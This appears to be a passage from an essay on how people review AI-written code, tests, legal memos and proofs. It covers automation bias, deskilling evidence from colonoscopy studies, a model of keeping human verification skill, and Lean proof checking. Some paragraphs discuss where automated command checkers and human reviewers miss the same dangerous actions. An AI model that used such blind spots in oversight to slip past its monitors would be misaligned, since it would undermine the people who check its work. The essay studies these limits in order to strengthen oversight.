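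The result is much less encouraging when both the code and the tests come from AI. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) used five language models to generate many programs and then examined test suites for them. Even after correction, the AI-written suites detected at most about 30 percent of the faults. This was so even when the models received inputs that triggered the faults and a description of what the program should do. With such an input in hand, all that remains is to state the right answer, so the models must often have got the answer wrong. (These were faults in AI-generated programs, which may differ from the ones that matter in real products.)

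The order in which a model writes code and tests also matters. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that when a model wrote tests after seeing faulty code, the tests detected only 14 percent of faults, significantly fewer than when it wrote them independently. The tests often contained the same mistake as the code. If the agent's program ignores refunds, a test based on that program will expect a total of $40 for the customer whose total should be zero, and the program will pass. The test will fail and raise an alarm only when somebody later corrects the program and the total changes to zero.

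*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) counted misguided tests, which pass on the faulty program and fail on the repaired one. Models wrote many more of them when given faulty code. Only 2.98 percent of their tests failed on the faulty version and passed on the repaired one, as a useful test should. This figure looks worse than it is because it is a percentage of tests, not bugs. One useful test among 30 is enough to reveal a fault, provided nobody dismisses the one failure as a bad test.

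A test that rests on the same misunderstanding as the program will agree with it even when both are wrong. The Royal Majesty's position alarm had the same weakness because it compared two calculations made from the same inputs. To be useful as an alarm, a test needs a separate source for the right answer, such as the customer's contract or a person who knows what a refund is supposed to do.

A reviewer could supply that independence by checking the tests instead of the code, since tests are shorter. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people can do this. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a result and raises an error if it isn't. Eighty-six Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, each judged ten AI-written assertions about short functions. The programmers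 could assume the functions were correct.

The programmers recognized 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, about the same as tossing a coin. Their confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 in both cases. For one function, which finds the items that two lists have in common, 92 percent accepted the correct assertion and only 10 percent rejected the incorrect one. Programmers who spotted an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted it. These times include no repair work, so they are cleaner evidence than the 10.8 minutes in *Looks Fine to Me* that catching errors takes longer.

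Explanations in plain English did not help. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, people were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with no explanation. Experience made no detectable difference in this study, although it did among Dissanayake's participants. Perhaps assertions are unfamiliar even to experienced programmers, while years of programming teach people where a billing function is likely to go wrong.

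The incorrect assertions in this experiment would have raised false alarms about a correct program. A false alarm at least makes somebody look, although they may then "repair" code that was right. An assertion that checks too little is closer to a broken alarm. Kaufman and colleagues give the example of a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some limit. The AI's assertion checked the answer only when it was yes, so a function that always answered no would pass every time. Participants had some sense of this weakness, but the correlation between how complete they rated an assertion and how many bugs it catches was only 0.18.

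The assertions came from older models and concerned single functions. Newer models probably write better ones, which would reduce the number of mistakes to find but would not necessarily make people better at finding them. (A formal proof lets a computer check every step of an argument, but someone still has to confirm that it proves the right thing.)

### Look-ups and second opinions

For legal work, the nearest thing to an alarm is a program that looks up each citation. In the court documents that Liu and colleagues had AI models write, GPT-5.1 invented or mismatched 6.57 percent of its citations. If the bakery memo's nine citations each carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one such error would be

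1 − (1 − 0.0657)⁹ = 46 percent.

Looking up the citations is well worth doing, and an AI system can do it before the lawyer sees the memo. Once the invented cases are gone, she still has to check whether the real cases support the argument and whether the memo omits any important ones. Green ticks beside the citations may make her less inclined to do so.

An AI reviewer can read the whole memo or program, so in principle it can object to things that no fixed test covers. In the public debate that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, some practitioners argue that AI reviewers make human review unnecessary, while others warn that developers will stop gaining the understanding they used to get from reviewing. How much an AI reviewer adds depends on what it catches and on whether it makes the same mistakes as the other people and programs checking the work.

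Suppose an AI reviewer catches 60 percent of silent defects and a person catches 39 percent. If their misses are unrelated, about 24 percent of the defects (0.4 × 0.61) get past both. If the person catches only defects that the AI reviewer has already caught, 40 percent get past both, the same as without her review.

In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, the automatic checker and people missed the same commands more often than chance would predict. The checker let through 116 of 1,053 commands, and people had refused 13.6 percent of all 1,053. If the two kinds of mistake were unrelated, people would have refused about 16 of the 116, but they refused six. The most likely reason is that some dangerous commands look harmless to both. However, judging a single command is much easier than judging a program's design, so the checker's high success rate can't be assumed to hold for silent defects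 in finished code.

The overlap is probably greatest when an agent reviews its own work. One of Dissanayake's participants copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle the unusual cases. Another asked it to generate tests and then ran them. Both were trying to check the code, but they relied on the system that had overlooked the problems to decide what could go wrong. A different model given only the original requirements would be more independent, although it may share tendencies from similar training.

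Human reviewers can lack independence as well. Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5 percent. That developer knows best what the program is for, but if she forgot to mention refunds in her instructions, she may well forget them again when she reviews the result. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if she counts as an independent reviewer, and less if she doesn't.

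### What happens when errors become rare

Better AI systems and better automatic checks both leave fewer defects for people to find, which may make people worse at finding them. In visual searches, such as looking for a weapon in X-ray images of luggage, psychologists have generally found that people miss a larger share of targets when few images contain one. Those searches take seconds and the searcher knows what a weapon looks like, so we can't infer much about the size of the effect for someone reading a pull request, but it is plausible that reviewers also miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare.

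*Looks Fine to Me* has a small piece of more direct evidence. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants repaired 12 of 24. When one correct program came in between, they repaired only 1 of 11. A single success may have restored their trust. But the second figure comes from six people, and across all tasks, participants did about as well after a visible failure (40 percent) as before one (39 percent). The researchers call the result suggestive.

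In that experiment, a third of the programs had silent defects and another third failed visibly. Few people would keep using an agent that failed so often. If rarity does lower catch rates, the 39 percent overestimates the rate in everyday review, although the experiment's low stakes and unfamiliar tasks may have lowered it.

One remedy is to plant defects so that reviewers always have something to find. Bainbridge warned against a version of this, artificially making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. The risk seems smaller in review because a team can plant a known fault in a pull request and remove it before the merge, and a reviewer who becomes more suspicious just reads more slowly. The team would also learn what share of faults its reviewers catch, which it can't see from ordinary work. But planted faults take up review time, and reviewers may get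 good at spotting the kind their colleagues tend to plant.

### Worse reviewers and fewer errors

A falling catch rate doesn't necessarily mean that more errors get through. If N is the number of outputs, d the share that is defective and c the catch rate, the expected number of missed defects is

N × d × (1 − c).

Suppose a team reviews 1,000 outputs from an early AI system and later 1,000 from a better one. The 39 percent catch rate comes from the experiment above, and the other rates are invented for illustration.

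| | Early system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Defective outputs | 20 (2 percent) | 5 (0.5 percent) |
| Catch rate | 39 percent | 20 percent |
| Defects caught | 7.8 | 1 |
| Defects missed | 12.2 | 4 |
| Hours of review per defect caught, at 30 minutes an output | 64 | 500 |

The reviewer has become about half as good at catching defects, yet only a third as many get through. Supervisors can get worse as automation improves, as Bainbridge's argument implies, while the product gets better. Managers may then want to stop reviewing altogether, since it now takes 500 hours of work to catch a single defect (last row).

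The gain disappears if output grows fast enough. The better system misses 4 defects per 1,000 outputs, so at 3,050 outputs it would miss as many as the early system did. At the company that He and colleagues studied, total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, which in this example would bring missed defects back to about 12.

A decline in catch rate can do the most damage where review used to work well. A reviewer who caught 39 percent of the early system's 20 defects missed 12.2. The better system produces only 5, so fewer would get through even if the team stopped reviewing entirely. In general, if the number of outputs stays the same and the defect rate falls by a larger percentage than the old catch rate, fewer defects get through even if the reviewer catches none. For a reviewer who caught 39 percent, a 40 percent fall in the defect rate is enough. A reviewer who caught 90 percent would have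 missed only 2 of the early system's 20 defects. If her catch rate also fell to 20 percent, she would miss 4 of the better system's 5, so twice as many would get through even though the AI makes a quarter as many errors.

Defects also differ in severity, which the comparison so far ignores. Suppose 19 of the early system's 20 defects are minor and cost $1,000 each if nobody catches them, while one is severe and costs $100,000. With a catch rate of 39 percent, the expected cost is 0.61 × $119,000, or about $73,000. The better system eliminates 15 of the minor defects but not the severe one, so the remaining five would cost $104,000 if nobody caught them. With a catch rate of 20 percent, the expected cost rises to about $83,000, even though only about a third as many defects get through.

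The errors that remain could easily be more severe on average if tests and AI reviewers mostly remove simple faults. Severe faults may be easier to catch because they do more visible damage, but some appear only under an unusual combination of events that nobody thinks to test. A reliable system may also be given more important work, where the same kind of mistake does more harm. Counts of past errors are a poor guide to severe ones, because a fault that occurs once in 1,000 outputs may well not appear in a team's first few hundred.

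A team can respond by spending more review time on some outputs than on others. If it can tell in advance which 50 of the 1,000 outputs could contain a severe fault, the 500 hours of review would allow ten hours for each. A change to the payment system is an obvious candidate, but a change to a shared date function that the payment system uses is much easier to overlook.

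## Does reviewing keep up the skill that reviewing needs?

A plant operator can watch a steady panel for a whole shift without making any decisions about the plant, while a reviewer spends the same hours following a program or an argument, questioning it and asking for changes. According to Bainbridge's skill premise, supervisors lose the knowledge they need because they no longer do the work. If reviewing is similar enough to doing the work, reviewers practise every day and the premise doesn't apply to them.

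### Reading, correcting and redoing

An agent might write a function that emails customers a reminder at nine in the morning in their own time zone. A reviewer can deal with it in at least three ways.

| What she does | Example | Knowledge she exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Reads it | Follows the code and checks that each step makes sense | Recognizing familiar patterns and following someone else's reasoning |
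| Corrects it | Finds out why customers in Arizona, where most clocks don't change, get the email an hour early in summer | Tracing a symptom to its cause and predicting what a repair will affect |
| Redoes it | Writes her own version before opening the agent's | Deciding what the function must handle and recalling how to handle it |

A reviewer relies least on her memory when she is reading, because the solution is already on the screen. If she has forgotten that some places don't change their clocks for daylight saving time, she can still follow code that allows for it. She has to remember this herself only if the agent left it out. So reading gives her little practice at recalling what should be there, which she must do to notice an omission.

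Correcting code is better practice, but a reviewer may only point out the error. If she writes "wrong hour in Arizona, please fix" and sends the code back, the agent traces the cause and repairs it. Redoing the function herself exercises all of these skills, but it takes the time that the agent was supposed to save.

Memory research gives this ranking some support. In experiments with word lists, people usually remember words better when they complete them themselves than when they only read them. But a program is much more complicated than a word list, and a reviewer who predicts what each line will do before checking it is doing more than reading. How much she practises depends on how she reviews, so two people with the same job may keep up very different skills.

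The warnings about AI reviewers that Agarwal and colleagues collected suggest that developers value review as a way to learn. But much of what they learn is about one program, such as where it stores customer addresses. A reviewer can get to know a program well while becoming slower at building or repairing programs.

Skill also depends on feedback, as Bainbridge noted. An operator who opens a valve sees the temperature move. A reviewer gets quick feedback when she objects, because a colleague or the agent either agrees or explains why she is wrong, but she may never hear about a silent defect she approved. She therefore has more chances to learn which of her objections were mistaken than which defects she missed. Feedback on missed defects seems to have helped the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*.

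### Three months of AI in Polish clinics

The most discussed evidence that using AI makes professionals less skilled comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

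The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of the 648 after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

These doctors probably hadn't forgotten how to recognize an adenoma. The 19 of them had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They also kept practising without AI, in 47 percent of the examinations that the researchers counted in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without it. That could harm patients as much as lost skill, but it fits the attention premise better than the skill premise.

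The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for people on their waiting lists, so the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. On the days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, no more than before AI was introduced. Their own searching may have got worse on those days too, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case doctors would have found fewer even if their skill had not declined.

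Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report another objection in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review of how AI compares with human experts. The objection is that there was no statistically significant fall in the number of adenomas or advanced adenomas found per examination, which is hard to reconcile with real skill loss. The evidence on all adenomas is weak support for this, because the number per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion (a fifth) as in the main result. The evidence on advanced adenomas is stronger, because doctors found them at almost exactly the same rate in both periods, though they are rare enough that a modest change could go unnoticed.

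In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favourable reading, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may practise spotting less and focus more on exposing the whole bowel lining or judging which growths matter. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. In reply, three of the study's authors called the study hypothesis-generating.

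### What happened after the AI was gone

A later Norwegian trial was better designed to detect lasting changes in skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth) of five millimetres or more.

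| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, so Pedersen and colleagues report neither a loss nor a gain in skill. But the estimate for the experienced doctors is imprecise. Its confidence interval (an odds ratio from 0.76 to 1.12) is consistent with a fall from 28 to roughly 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. AI also had no measurable effect on these six doctors while they had it, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to rely on it.

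Both studies can be right. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear after people stop using AI. If so, the harm is more likely to be slack attention than lost knowledge. Reviewers would still have reason to worry, because most of them will keep using AI, as the Polish doctors did.

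*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year study of 53 doctors, some of whose patients had colonoscopies without AI. In those examinations, doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. Ordinary learning over three years could have hidden a loss of skill, so this result is reassuring about patients but less informative about AI's effect on the doctors' skill.

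All of these doctors searched as they moved a camera through a patient, which is quite different from judging a finished document. *Augmentation or erosion?* surveyed research on clinical reasoning and identified no direct evidence of lost skill other than the Polish study. For software, Margondai and colleagues found industry statistics and developers' own reports of lost skill, but no causal evidence.

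### Which skills fade

In a 2014 simulator study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, airline pilots who relied on cockpit automation kept their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires (cited in Gan and Gan, 2026, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*). Margondai and colleagues list the weakened abilities as keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Gan and Gan also cite an older review of research on skill retention, which found that unused cognitive skills decay faster than physical ones.

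Reviewers don't need an operator's manual skill. They mostly need thinking skills, which seem to fade faster. However, the pilots' thinking deteriorated in a job where automation did most of the flying, while a reviewer who diagnoses faults every day is using the skill that those pilots weren't using.

Long experience may protect reviewers' skill less than managers assume. In a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying practice was a better predictor than total flight experience of how well they flew a precision approach by hand. This is a correlation, and pilots who are good at manual flying may choose to do more of it. But if the same is true of programming, what reviewers have worked on in the past few months should matter more to a company than how long they have been engineers.

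Calculators are the usual counterexample to the idea that relying on a tool weakens skill. Two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that using calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. Margondai and colleagues point out that a calculator does the arithmetic and leaves the reasoning to the person, whereas generative AI can do both. They present this as a hypothesis about why AI might be worse for skill, with little good evidence so far. A reviewer of AI-written work is in the less favourable position, because the agent has already written the whole program or memo. A survey of 319 knowledge workers found that those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking when they used it, but this doesn't show whether they had lost the ability.

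### Newcomers who never learn

Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may never develop the basic skills for tasks they give to agents. An experienced programmer who forgets something about time zones can recover it with an afternoon's practice, but a newcomer who has only ever approved an agent's time-zone code has no earlier skill to recover. The same can happen to an expert who uses an agent to write in a programming language she doesn't know.

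The results for the less experienced doctors in Norway hint at this. AI raised their detection rate while they used it, but their later rate, adjusted for differences between the doctors, was almost the same as before they started using it (odds ratio 1.03), even though they had gained an average of 17 months of experience by then. AI may have slowed their learning, or they may have had little left to learn, since trainees in another study stopped improving after about 300 colonoscopies. The trial can't show which explanation is right, because it had no group of trainees who learned without AI, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

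Gan and Gan cite a 2026 experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin on people learning a new programming library, a package of ready-made code. AI assistance affected what they learned, and the effect varied with how they used it. Someone who asks an assistant to explain an error is likely to learn more than someone who pastes in the answer.

Reviewing might even help newcomers learn faster. Apprentices in many trades study other people's finished work, and a junior programmer who used to write two small programs a week can now read twenty. But unless someone more experienced tells her which of the twenty are wrong, she may learn the agent's mistakes as good practice. The results by level of experience in *Looks Fine to Me* suggest that she is also a weaker safeguard until she has learned more.

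A team can lose its skill even if none of its members forgets anything. A team that starts with 20 experienced reviewers and loses a tenth of them every year will have fewer than ten left after seven years if none of the newcomers becomes skilled. The team can hire experienced people from elsewhere, but only as long as other employers still train them. Studies that test the same experts before and after AI is introduced, such as the one in Poland, would miss this kind of decline.

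### Does better AI take away the practice?

A reviewer of unreliable AI gets constant practice at finding faults and working out what caused them, like Bainbridge's operators who face frequent alarms. She gets less practice when the AI is better.

In the example of the improving AI system, a reviewer caught 7.8 defects per 1,000 outputs from the early system and one per 1,000 from the better system. If she reviews 1,000 outputs a month, she goes from diagnosing about 94 faults a year to diagnosing 12. She reads as much as before, so she probably stays good at reading but gets out of practice at diagnosis. The simple faults that a beginner could learn from are also likely to disappear first.

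Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of this problem. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They imagine an organization that wants to catch a particular kind of error using trained people and an automated checker. The evidence from different sources adds up, and the share of errors that the organization detects is

Φ(√(B + K + C) − 1.645).

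B is the strength of the evidence available to people without special training, K is what trained people add, and C is what the checker adds. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a score into a share between 0 and 1. The 1.645 keeps false alarms at 5 percent. When the checker breaks down, C falls to zero.

Human skill, K, shrinks by 15 percent each period unless the organization pays for training or has people practice by doing some of the routine work themselves. The organization anticipates this decline and chooses how much to spend by weighing the cost against the harm from missed errors. The table shows what happens when the checker fails after working for a long time.

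| Checker | C | K | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These numbers are illustrative. Gan and Gan acknowledge that they chose the rate of forgetting, the costs and the frequency of breakdowns rather than measuring them. A "period" has no set length, so the recovery could take ten weeks or ten years.

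The formula shows why a sensible organization would let its skill decline when it has a good checker. While the most informative checker works, raising skill (K) from 0.48 to 5.12 would increase detection only from 99.3 to 99.9 percent. With the least informative checker, the same increase would raise detection from 53 to 87 percent. Managers with the most informative checker would therefore see almost no benefit from paying for training until the checker fails.

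The most informative checker can still be the right choice. Averaged over a long history of working and broken periods, an organization that uses it misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15 percent for one that uses the least informative checker. It does worse only during breakdowns, when it misses 41.3 percent compared with 23 percent. The result also depends on how much of the harm from errors the organization bears. An organization with the intermediate checker that bears only 30 percent of the harm keeps so little skill that it detects 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50 percent.

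The model assumes that people maintain their skill through training and the routine work they keep for practice, and that ordinary work with the checker adds nothing. If close reading of already checked work preserves some skill, the figure of 21.5 percent is too low. The model also assumes that people combine their own evidence with the checker's as well as possible. If they defer to the checker instead, the figure of 99.3 percent is too high.

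A reviewer has ways of coping with a broken checker that a plant operator may lack. She can often wait until it works again, and Gan and Gan note that an organization that can safely delay decisions may need little or no reserve of human skill. She can also reject work on weaker suspicion. If the organization with the most informative checker tolerates false alarms in 20 percent of sound cases, it detects 50.6 percent of errors at the start of a breakdown instead of 21.5 percent. But both responses work only if somebody knows that the checker has failed. If it starts missing faults in a new kind of program without any sign of failure, the reviewer has no reason to wait or be stricter.

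### Rules that require practice

Regulators have long required some operators to stay in practice, and Gan and Gan describe two American examples. A reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming. Every licensed operator also takes an annual operating test and practises specified abnormal events each year, on a simulator where necessary. To fly a given type of aircraft, an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type within the previous 90 days.

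Encouraging practice without setting a fixed requirement seems to work less well, or is at least harder to check. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often during normal operations. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency could not easily determine how often pilots did so.

Gan and Gan suggest that people who check work with an automated checker do a minimum amount of checking without it, take a regular unaided test on cases with known answers, and work under supervision if they fall below the minimum. A rule that only counted hours of reviewing, as the reactor rule counts shifts, would be useless because every full-time reviewer would already meet it.

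The test would take a long time. Gan and Gan give an example with 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones. At 30 minutes a case, that is 100 hours, or almost 17 six-hour days. A test of that size can distinguish someone who would catch half of the errors from someone who would catch 90 percent, but it can't detect how much someone forgets in one period. A team of ten could divide the cases and spend ten hours each, but the results would measure the team's skill and show little about any one person's. If the errors are planted, the test also covers only the kinds that somebody thought to plant.

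Practice takes less time than testing. A reviewer with 30 hours a week for reviewing could spend three of them writing one item herself before she opens the agent's version, which resembles Bainbridge's suggestion of a short period of manual control in each shift. Comparing the two versions would also give her some of the feedback that approvals don't, because each difference is something that she or the agent may have overlooked. But nobody knows whether a tenth of her time is enough, and a manager facing a growing queue will be tempted to cut those three hours first.

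A reviewer also needs to practise whatever she may one day have to do. Regular unaided reviewing prepares her to catch faults when the checker is down. It prepares her much less for repairing a large billing system that no agent can fix. To be ready for that, she would have to keep writing and debugging substantial programs.

An organization can't wait until it has a problem to start keeping up its skills. Gan and Gan give the example of a team that needs a skill level of 1, loses 10 percent of its skill each period and has to wait four periods for new training to take effect. To avoid falling below 1 before then, it must start with 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.37. The extra 37 percent looks like waste as long as the checker works.

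Newcomers need a different rule, since they have no skill to maintain yet. In the same exchange of letters about the Polish study, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommend that trainees regularly work with the AI switched off and take structured tests of competence. In a software team, newcomers might write and debug their own programs for some months before their approval counts in code review.

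An employer could find out how much practice any of these people need. Gan and Gan propose introducing a checker to different teams in random order, testing everyone without it at intervals, and randomly giving some teams extra training. If unaided detection fell in the teams that had used the checker longest, and fell less in those with extra training, that would be good evidence that loss of practice caused the decline.

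## Can people judge work better than any they could produce?

Bainbridge had two cases in mind when she called the monitor's task impossible, and the first is much easier for a reviewer. In that case, the computer follows rules written by engineers, such as a fixed formula for a valve setting, so an engineer with the recorded readings can redo the calculation the next morning. In the second, the owners gave the decision to a computer because "human judgement and intuitive reasoning are not adequate" for it, so an engineer who disagrees has only that same judgement to rely on. Bainbridge asked which of the computer's decisions the monitor should accept in the second case, but did not answer.

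AI-written work usually lacks the written rules that make the first case manageable. A language model acquires its abilities through training, and its developers never wrote down the rules for a good contract or a good program. Even a reviewer with a free week therefore has no formula for recalculating the answer. But the work belongs to the second case only if the AI is better at it than the reviewer, and often it isn't. Many employers use AI because it is fast and cheap. A senior engineer who finds a beginner's mistake in an agent's code is correcting work she could have done better herself, as she does with a trainee.

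In a growing number of fields, AI produces better work than its reviewers could. Margondai and colleagues trace how quickly AI has overtaken experts on questions with definite answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, specialists scored 65 percent in late 2023 and the best model scored 39 percent. Within about a year, models had passed the specialists. In another comparison, an AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80 percent of 304 published medical cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20 percent. That comparison favors the AI, since the cases were unusually hard and the doctors were generalists who could not look anything up or consult a colleague. Still, a doctor who solves one such case in five can't review the AI's diagnosis just by comparing it with her own.

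Suppose an AI system answers 95 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a reviewer answers 80 percent correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 23 questions in every 100, and the AI will be right on 19 of those. If the reviewer overrules the AI whenever they disagree, accuracy falls to 80 percent, and if she never does, it stays at 95. To improve accuracy, she needs a way to settle disagreements that is right more than 19 times out of 23, or about 83 percent of the time. Looking something up might be that reliable, but thinking harder about her first opinion probably isn't.

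Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, which Margondai and colleagues discuss. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better. This average may not hold for someone reviewing code, because the results varied widely, most of the experiments predate today's language models, and many used simple classifiers.

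### When checking is easier than doing

Some answers are far easier to check than to find. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, a person can try dividing it by each prime number in turn. The first 22 primes fail, and the 23rd, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. Someone who already has the answer only needs to multiply 83 by 97. A clever person might find the answer faster by noticing that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), but checking the answer doesn't require that insight.

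There is usually no such short check to show that a long payments program never pays anyone twice. Suppose the program handles 40 invoices, and each may be new, paid or waiting for another attempt. That makes 3⁴⁰ combinations, or about 12 billion billion. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 385 years to test them all. Mathematicians have also proved that no method can settle questions of this kind for every possible program.

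A claim that a program has a fault is much easier to check than a claim that it has none. If someone reports that the program pays a supplier twice when the bank's reply arrives late, the reviewer can run that case and see whether it does. So a reviewer can often confirm a fault that she would never have found herself, although she can't confirm that there are no faults.

The way a program is written also affects how hard it is to check. For example, the author could give every payment a number and have the database refuse a second payment with the same number. The reviewer then only has to confirm that each debt always keeps the same number and that no payment bypasses the database, which may mean reading fifty lines instead of five thousand.

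| Work | What can settle whether it is right | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Factors of a number | One multiplication | Nothing |
| Formal proof | A computer's check of every step | Whether the theorem is the one people meant |
| Program | One failing case, if it is wrong | Faults in cases that nobody tried |
| Forecast | Many outcomes, after the events | Whether this particular forecast was a good one |
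| Policy advice | Partial evidence, often years later | What would have happened otherwise, and whether the aim was right |

A forecast is hard to check even once the outcome is known. Suppose an AI system gives a product an 80 percent chance of selling out by Christmas, and the manager would have said 60 percent. Either outcome is compatible with both figures. The manager would need something like 35 or 40 such forecasts to tell with reasonable confidence which figure was closer, and at one a month that would take about three years.

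Policy advice is harder to judge. If a city abolishes bus fares on an AI system's advice and traffic falls, nobody can observe how much traffic there would have been with the fares in place, and residents may disagree about whether the change was worth the money. Experts disagree about more routine work too. For GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, OpenAI had people with an average of fourteen years' experience compare finished pieces of work without knowing who had made them. Margondai and colleagues note that agreement among the graders was limited.

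### A proof that a computer can check

People reviewing work better than they could produce are best off when it comes with a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines this as a proof checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Thomas Hales came to the subject through his own proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres. The proof combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts that after years of review the journal's referees were unable to certify the proof as a whole, so experts had met work they could not fully check before AI wrote any of it.

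Many mathematicians now use Lean, a programming language in which a person or an AI system writes out a theorem and every step of its proof. A small program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows. This turns Bainbridge's second case into her first, because the kernel's rules are fully specified and anyone can run the check again, however the AI found the proof. Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let it accept a false proof. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

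Until recently, writing a proof in this form took too much labour for everyday use. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to formalize OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI did it in 17 hours, though an hour of a company's computing isn't equivalent to an hour of one person's work. The estimate also rests on a guess that a page of research takes 20 times as much work as a page of an undergraduate textbook. If that guess is ten times too high, people would still need 13,280 hours, so the saving would still be large.

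On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, with the help of Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean. A person who looked at one line a second, without sleep, would need 197 days to get through them. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof a day later. Its staff did not need to be able to prove the hypothesis or even follow the argument. If the check holds up, people have good reason to accept work that nobody is able to read, let alone write.

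### What the checker leaves to people

A formal proof establishes only the statement its author wrote in code, so a person still has to decide whether that is the right statement. Suppose an agent proves that its payments program never sends two payments with the same number. A program that never pays anybody meets this condition. So does a program that gives each attempt at the same payment a new number, even though it may pay a supplier twice. The proof is correct in both cases, and the reviewer can see the problem only if she knows what the business needs.

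OpenAI's release of mathematics on 6 October 2026 shows how much of this work there can be. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the 722 manuscripts reported progress on 372 problems. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that it was sharing formalizations of many of the proofs and would add more. Around 45 percent of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language.

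Readers can't take the presence of Lean code as proof of a paper's main theorem. According to a passage from the blog quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 theorems have Lean code, but for around 38 of them (13 percent) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. To find this gap, a mathematician needs to know what the conjecture covers but doesn't need to be able to prove it.

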